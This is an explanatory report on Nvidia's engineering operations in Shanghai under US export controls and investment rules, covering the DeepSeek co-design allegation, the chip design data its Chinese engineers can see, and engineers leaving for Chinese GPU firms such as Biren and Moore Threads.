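Software work is usually easier to do under the export controls. Nvidia publishes the source code of several libraries that its engineers in China work on, and the controls do not cover published code. Work on driving software is also mostly permitted, since the 2023 limits exempt chips that have a total processing performance (TPP) below 4,800 and are not designed or marketed for data centers.

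### Investment rules and the Hawley bill

The Treasury Department's outbound investment rules, which took effect on 2 January 2025, restrict American investment in Chinese work on semiconductors, quantum technology and AI. They can apply to a company's own site. The rules cover a lease if the American company knows or plans that it will lead a Chinese entity to start a covered activity, such as designing integrated circuits. Nvidia's Shanghai subsidiary is a Chinese entity under the rules because it is organized in China.

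Even so, the rules probably did not apply to the Shanghai project. They exempt transactions between a parent company and a subsidiary that maintain work begun before the rules took effect, and Nvidia's subsidiary had designed chips for almost two decades. Moving existing engineers to a new building fits that exemption well, but a new line of work might not. The rules require companies to notify the Treasury about some AI systems intended to control robots. If the robotics team that Nvidia advertised in 2026 was the subsidiary's first work of that kind, Nvidia might have to file a notice, but it would not have to close the team.

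In January 2025, Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, proposed a much stricter law, the Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act. It would have barred American companies from conducting AI research and development in China. The ban would almost certainly have covered Nvidia's self-driving research and much of its AI software work, in new and existing offices alike. Whether it covered chip layout would have depended on how broadly officials read the bill's definition of AI. Congress did not pass the bill that year, so Nvidia could still do research in Shanghai, subject to rules on what it transferred.

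### The rules in 2026

In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) loosened the controls on finished chips by replacing the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for some chips going to China. The policy covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, so memory speed is now part of a published threshold. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) lists the H200, an H100 with more and faster memory, among the chips that qualify.

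Under the conditions in the Federal Register (2026), a company's shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half of what it ships to US customers, and production for China may not take foundry capacity from American buyers. Chips must also pass independent testing in the United States. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) explains that the Chinese buyer has to screen its own customers so that no banned organization can use the chips remotely.

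The new policy applies to chips exported from the United States, and these conditions do not extend it to design data. Nvidia could therefore get a license to sell an H200 to a Chinese company and still face a presumption of denial if it asked to send the H200's layout to its own engineers in Shanghai. One reason to treat designs differently is that a rival could learn from them how to build its own chip, whereas someone who buys a chip can only use it.

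In November the government tightened the rules on remote computing. Since 2009 BIS had held that renting out computing power over the internet was not an export. It had also held that letting foreigners use software on a US server was not an export if they received no code or controlled technology, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), filed on 16 November and in force three days later, requires a supplier to get a license before sending advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if it knows that the center will provide large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China.

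The threshold is a combined total processing performance (TPP) of 12 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is about 760 H100s. Some of Nvidia's staff in China maintain computing clusters for customers. Guan and colleagues reported that these employees feared losing work if those customers could no longer rent chips abroad.

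The rule could also affect engineers who test chips remotely, as some in China do with equipment in India. A small test laboratory would fall below the threshold. The rule might apply to a larger one, depending on whether Nvidia's Shanghai subsidiary counts as "headquartered" in China. The rule covers companies with either a headquarters or an ultimate parent there, so on a literal reading it could cover the subsidiary even though its parent company is American.

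Foundries, the factories that make chips for other companies, must presume that an advanced chip is restricted unless they can show otherwise. In the November rule, BIS removed some of the ways to show this for chip designers in countries that need a license for AI chips. This should matter less to Nvidia, a US company, than to Chinese competitors that want foreign foundries to make their designs, including any founded by former Nvidia engineers.

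Nvidia planned to begin small shipments of another chip for China by the end of 2026, according to two employees cited in Liu's *Nvidia Plots China Comeback With New AI Chip*, which also reports that several Chinese customers had already placed orders. For Nvidia to sell it without a license, the chip would have to stay below the 2023 computing limits and, if the April 2025 terms still apply, below the H20's bandwidth. A faster chip would need a license and might qualify for the case-by-case review introduced in January.

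## Does engineering in China help Chinese firms get around the controls?

Nvidia can legally employ engineers in Shanghai, but doing so could still weaken the export controls if designs leaked to Chinese companies, or if the engineers gave Chinese customers technical help or left for Chinese rivals. There is no publicly documented leak of a GPU design from Shanghai. A congressional committee says Nvidia helped DeepSeek, but the public evidence doesn't show how much the help mattered or whether anyone in China gave it. Former Nvidia employees have helped build Chinese chip companies, and closing the Shanghai office would probably send more engineers to such companies, at least for a few years.

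### What the Shanghai engineers can see

The best account of the chip work comes from employees Guan and colleagues interviewed. According to one of them, Shanghai engineers have never been able to see the RTL source code of Nvidia's GPUs. On data center GPUs, they mainly do physical implementation, verification and tests of finished chips. They join some other projects earlier and help with the architecture of certain CPUs and Tegra chips.

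RTL source code would be the most valuable file for a rival, because engineers can read it, change it and reuse parts of it in another chip. Before physical implementation, software normally converts the code into a netlist, which lists the logic gates and the wires between them. Someone who stole a netlist would have the working circuit for part of a GPU, but would struggle to alter it because the netlist gives few clues about what each group of gates does. A stolen layout would be even harder to reuse, because engineers draw it for one factory's manufacturing process, and a Chinese company would have to redo it for a domestic factory.

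An engineer could more easily take away know-how, which doesn't require stealing files. Examples include how Nvidia divides a large chip into blocks, supplies them with power and gets signals across the silicon on time.

Verification can reveal less. In one employee's example, headquarters sends 100 test cases. An engineer in China can run them all and return the results, but can't trace a failure very far without the source code. Such work could show a competitor which features a future chip will have, and tests on finished samples could also show its speed, power use and defects. This would help the competitor plan a product, but wouldn't show how to build one.

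Nvidia has also limited what reaches China. After the United States tightened its controls in 2022, the company had trouble sending samples of some advanced GPUs there, so it moved part of the testing to India. The hardware stays out of China, but engineers from China still see the measurements by traveling to India or connecting to the equipment remotely. In 2026 Nvidia began restricting some low-level software interfaces that its Chinese teams had been able to use, according to a person close to its China operation.

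These details come from a few anonymous people, and Nvidia has not confirmed them. They are fairly credible because the employee who described the test cases wasn't defending the company. He was complaining, because he feared that AI coding agents would soon take over such limited work. A job advertisement quoted in the senators' letter, which is on the Senate Banking Committee's website, fits this account less well. It sought an engineer in Shanghai to "develop and optimize globally competitive ASIC designs". An ASIC is a chip made for a particular purpose, and ASIC engineers often write RTL source code. The quoted line doesn't name a product, so the job may have involved one of the chips that the Shanghai team works on earlier in the process.

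The employees' account does not contradict Nvidia, which in May 2025 denied only that it was sending GPU designs to China to be modified to comply with the export controls.

The senators cited no theft from the Shanghai site. According to AP's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns after his affair raises national security concerns* (2026), the espionage suspicions that preceded Huang's resignation in November 2026 concerned a former Megaspeed executive rather than Nvidia's engineers in China. The lack of a known case is only modest evidence of safety, because a company that discovers a theft may deal with it privately and, as the senators argued, someone can copy a file without leaving physical evidence. Wholesale copying would be harder to hide because chip companies routinely take apart competitors' products.

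### What DeepSeek got from Nvidia

John Moolenaar, the chairman of the House China committee, has made the most specific allegation that Nvidia helped a Chinese company. On 28 January 2026 he wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about records Nvidia had given the committee. In the letter, published by the House China committee (2026), he wrote that Nvidia's "technology development personnel" had helped DeepSeek train its models much more efficiently through an "optimized co-design of algorithms, frameworks, and hardware". He also quoted internal Nvidia reporting that DeepSeek's V3 model had needed only 2.788 million GPU-hours (hours of work by a single chip) on the H800. He concluded that Nvidia had undermined the limits the export controls were supposed to impose.

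Both quotations appear word for word in *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), where DeepSeek wrote that it had kept costs low through "our optimized co-design", meaning its own. Someone at Nvidia most likely copied the phrases from the report when describing V3 to colleagues. If so, the quotations show that Nvidia's staff followed DeepSeek's work closely, but not that they did that work. The headline of Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Worked to ‘Co-Design’ DeepSeek Model, US Lawmaker Says* (2026) therefore relies on a phrase that DeepSeek had used about itself.

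DeepSeek also wrote that its own engineers had built the training software "from the ground up", and it thanked nobody at Nvidia in its list of contributors. Nvidia could still have helped substantially, since companies often leave suppliers out of their acknowledgments. Moolenaar had access to records that he did not quote, and they may describe specific help.

DeepSeek's software had to make up for the H800's main handicap, its slow links to other GPUs in the same server. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) gives the links' speed as 400 gigabytes per second, down from 900 on the H100. V3 depends heavily on such links because it is a "mixture of experts". Its 671 billion parameters include many separate groups, called experts, and the model uses only about 37 billion to process each token, or small piece of text. The experts are spread over many GPUs, so the system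 has to send each token's data to the right ones and collect the results. In DeepSeek's setup, this communication would have taken about as long as the calculations.

DeepSeek's engineers reduced the cost in several ways:

- They limited each token to experts on at most four servers. The data crosses the slower network once for each server, and the faster links inside the server carry it to the right GPUs.
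- They scheduled the work so that a GPU could calculate with one batch of data while another batch was in transit.
- They set aside 20 of the 132 computing units on each H800 to manage the traffic.
- They did most of the heavy calculations with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, which in theory doubles the speed. In trials on smaller models, the training error stayed within 0.25 percent of the 16-bit result.

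*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares V3's 2.788 million H800 hours with the 30.84 million H100 hours that Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B, a model of similar or lower quality. The model's design, rather than clever use of the chip, accounts for nearly all of this elevenfold difference. Zhao and colleagues estimate that training V3 takes about 250 billion operations per token, against 2,448 billion for Llama, and both models were trained on roughly 15 trillion tokens. The software tuning kept the H800's slow links from undoing that reduction in computation. Any help from Nvidia's engineers would most naturally have been with the tuning, while DeepSeek itself chose the mixture-of-experts design.

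Better software gets more work out of each chip, but the controls still limited how many chips DeepSeek could use. Its network design could have connected 16,384 GPUs, but the company deployed just over 2,000 because of what Zhao and colleagues call "policy and regulatory constraints". DeepSeek's chief executive has said that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money.

DeepSeek could also obtain the H800 legally, since Nvidia was allowed to sell it in China until October 2023. Making efficient use of a legally obtained chip doesn't evade the controls. Moolenaar still has a point about the effect, because software made up for much of the handicap that had kept the H800 within the limits.

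Moolenaar did not say where Nvidia's "technology development personnel" worked, so his letter does not connect them to Shanghai. But Nvidia has people in China who could give such help. According to Guan and colleagues, it created a job there for an "open-source model product manager". The manager works with the teams behind the Chinese models Qwen, Kimi and MiniMax, tries to get new models before their release, and arranges for engineers to adapt them to Nvidia's chips.

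Nvidia's engineers in mainland China also work on CUTLASS, a library of code for the matrix calculations that AI models depend on. DeepSeek cited CUTLASS for a technique that helped keep V3's 8-bit calculations accurate. This is the most concrete public link between V3 and software that Nvidia develops partly in China. But CUTLASS is public, so DeepSeek could have used it even if Nvidia had developed it entirely in California.

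Nvidia learned from DeepSeek as well. In its technical report, DeepSeek asked chipmakers to free up the 20 computing units it had reserved for communication. Nvidia later changed its communication software to use fewer units, which also benefits other customers.

In response to Moolenaar's letter, Nvidia told Reuters that China had more than enough domestic chips for military use and that it would make no sense for the Chinese military to depend on American technology (Reuters report in The Standard, *Nvidia helped DeepSeek hone AI models later used by China’s military*). Nvidia added that the administration's critics were unintentionally helping foreign competitors. 3DTested's *Nvidia says Chinese military dependence on American tech would be nonsensical* points out that none of this directly addressed the allegation of technical help.

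Moolenaar's letter contains a better defense of Nvidia. He wrote that DeepSeek had looked like a civilian research lab at the time, that it was on no US blacklist, and that Nvidia had treated it as "a legitimate commercial partner deserving of standard technical support". Researchers reported only later that Chinese military institutions, including hospitals, were using its models. Moolenaar argued that if Nvidia could not foresee this, no exporter can reliably promise that a Chinese customer will stay civilian. That is a serious objection to selling chips to Chinese companies, but it applies wherever Nvidia's engineers work. He asked for tighter rules on H200 buyers and restrictions on Chinese AI models in the United States, but did not ask Nvidia to move engineers out of China.

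### Engineers who leave

The senators cited Biren Technology as their example of lost talent and described it as founded by former Nvidia employees based in China, which is only partly right. Zhang Wen, who founded Biren in 2019, had been president of the Chinese AI company SenseTime, according to Fortune's *AI chip designer Biren’s shares surge 76% on debut in Hong Kong* (2026). TechPowerUp's *Chinese GPU Maker Biren Technology Loses its Co-Founder* describes the founding group as veterans of Nvidia, Qualcomm and Alibaba.

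Zhang, who called himself a "headhunter", began recruiting by asking a fellow Harvard graduate for a list of the best people in the GPU industry, according to South China Morning Post's *Tech war*. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese GPU Developer Poaches New VP From Nvidia* reported that Biren later hired Yang Chaoyuan, who had led Nvidia's research and development in Shanghai. Yang was not a founder, but his move links the Shanghai site directly to a Chinese rival, so it supports the senators' concern better than their own description does.

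Biren has had a mixed record since. One co-founder left in March 2023 and another, Xu Lingjie, in January 2024, according to China Money Network's *Second Co-Founder Exits China’s Nvidia Challenger Biren Tech* (2024). Between the two departures, the United States put the company on the Entity List. After leaving, Xu started a Shanghai company that works on data centers, according to Yicai's *Blacklisted Chinese Chipmaker Biren’s Co-Founder Moves On to Form New AI Firm*. Biren still went public in Hong Kong in January 2026, and its shares rose 76 percent on the first day.

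Moore Threads has a clearer connection to Nvidia because Zhang Jianzhong, who had run Nvidia's business in China, founded it in 2020. It listed in Shanghai on 5 December 2025 and now plans a Hong Kong listing, according to *China’s ‘Nvidia alternative’ Moore Threads posts 147.42% growth in H1 revenue* (Chi, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 1.55 billion yuan (about $230 million), nearly 19 times the figure a year earlier. It also made a small profit, although it had not expected one until 2027, according to Securities Times' *国产GPU巨头宣布：扭亏，营收暴增超1700%* (2026).

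Moore Threads is still small and short of cash. In the first nine months of 2026, it spent 3.3 billion yuan more on operations than it took in, and it ended the period with inventory worth more than its revenue for those months, according to Yicai's *摩尔线程第三季度扭亏，季度末存货超过前三季度营收* (2026). Nvidia's revenue in China averaged more than $4 billion a quarter in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, about 18 times Moore Threads' revenue in its best quarter.

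The founder's background complicates the senators' argument. Zhang Jianzhong managed Nvidia's commercial business in China, a job Nvidia would have needed to fill even if it had done no engineering there. But a GPU company also needs engineers, and Nvidia's Chinese offices were an obvious place to look for them.

Few of those engineers leave in a normal year. In January 2025 Huang put annual turnover among Nvidia's staff in China at about 0.9 percent, which would be roughly 36 people out of 4,000. One recruiter said they had never hired anyone away from the company. Pay is much of the reason. Employees told Guan and colleagues that about half of their agreed pay came as stock, usually released over four years. At its peak, the share price was more than ten times what it had been four years earlier.

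Closing the Shanghai office would remove that incentive for about 2,000 people at once, more than 50 times the number who leave Nvidia's whole Chinese workforce in a typical year. Some would accept transfers abroad, and others would join carmakers or internet companies. But even if only one in ten joined a Chinese chip designer, those roughly 200 people would equal more than five years of departures at the current rate.

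One longer-term argument for the senators' position is that an open office keeps training people. The average turnover rate also doesn't show who leaves, and one research director may be worth more to a rival than dozens of test engineers. The rate could rise if the stock stopped climbing or staff lost confidence in the company. After Huang resigned in November 2026, some employees in China began sending out résumés. Closing the office would eventually end the supply of Nvidia-trained engineers, but Chinese GPU companies are now large enough to train their own. Over the next few years, closure would probably help those companies more than it hurt them.

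### The case for staying

Nvidia's main argument for working with Chinese developers is about software. Programmers who write for CUDA have to rework and retest their code to use another company's chips, so each CUDA project gives them a reason to buy Nvidia's next GPU. In July 2025 a spokesperson told Export Compliance Daily that "every model should run best on the U.S. technology stack", which would encourage other countries to choose American products.

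Huang had made a similar case that May, in a question-and-answer session transcribed in Tom's Hardware's *Export control was a failure* (2025). He said Nvidia wanted China's AI researchers to build on its technology. He called DeepSeek's use of Nvidia chips "a gift to us", because its freely available models ran well on Nvidia hardware everywhere. Local engineers can help by working closely with Chinese labs and adapting Nvidia's software before a new model comes out. Moore Threads is competing with Nvidia for these developers and says it supports new DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi models on the day they are released.

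In a related criticism, Reason magazine's *Elizabeth Warren and Jim Banks Attack Nvidia for Expanding Its Chinese Facility* argues that the senators never explained why assigning more people to comply with export rules was evidence of noncompliance. It also notes that Nvidia stopped selling the H20 as soon as the government required a license, which cost the company $4.5 billion. It warns that if Nvidia left the Chinese market, China would become self-sufficient instead of relying on American technology. The point about compliance is a good answer to any suggestion that Nvidia broke the law, but not to the complaint about the spirit of the rules.

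Events have partly tested Reason's prediction about self-sufficiency. Huang said in May 2025 that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from nearly 95 percent to 50 percent in four years, and by November 2026 the company considered itself effectively shut out of the country's AI data centers. Chinese chipmakers grew quickly over the same period. *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings* (Zhang, 2026), another Global Times article, cites analysts who said that developers were turning to compatibility layers, software that helps existing programs run on domestic chips. Nvidia kept about 4,000 employees in China throughout this time. Its engineers there may slow the move to Chinese chips, but they can't prevent it if customers can't buy Nvidia's.

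Demand for Nvidia's products has survived, however. A Reuters review, published by AsiaOne as *Huang exit and US scrutiny imperil $3.9b in Chinese AI projects* (2026), found more than $3 billion worth of Chinese computing projects designed around Nvidia's restricted processors. That suggests Chinese developers still rely heavily on Nvidia, as the company hoped. It also shows a drawback of that strategy, because good software makes smuggled GPUs more useful as well as legal ones.

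The support that keeps Chinese labs on Nvidia's chips also makes the labs stronger. Huang came close to conceding this when he said that researchers without enough Nvidia chips would "use the second best". If the alternative is worse, Nvidia's help gives Chinese labs an advantage they would otherwise lack, at least until domestic chips catch up. Some of the benefit may also pass to Nvidia's competitors. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) describes DeepSeek's methods for running its models efficiently on H800s as a useful reference for running them on Huawei's system.

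Whether this trade-off is good for the United States depends on which matters more to it, selling the chips that the world's AI runs on or holding back Chinese AI models. Closing the Shanghai office would be a poor way to hold back those models, because Chinese labs could still download Nvidia's public libraries and get answers from its engineers in other countries. To stop this help, a government would have to restrict the support Nvidia gives to particular customers, wherever its engineers work.
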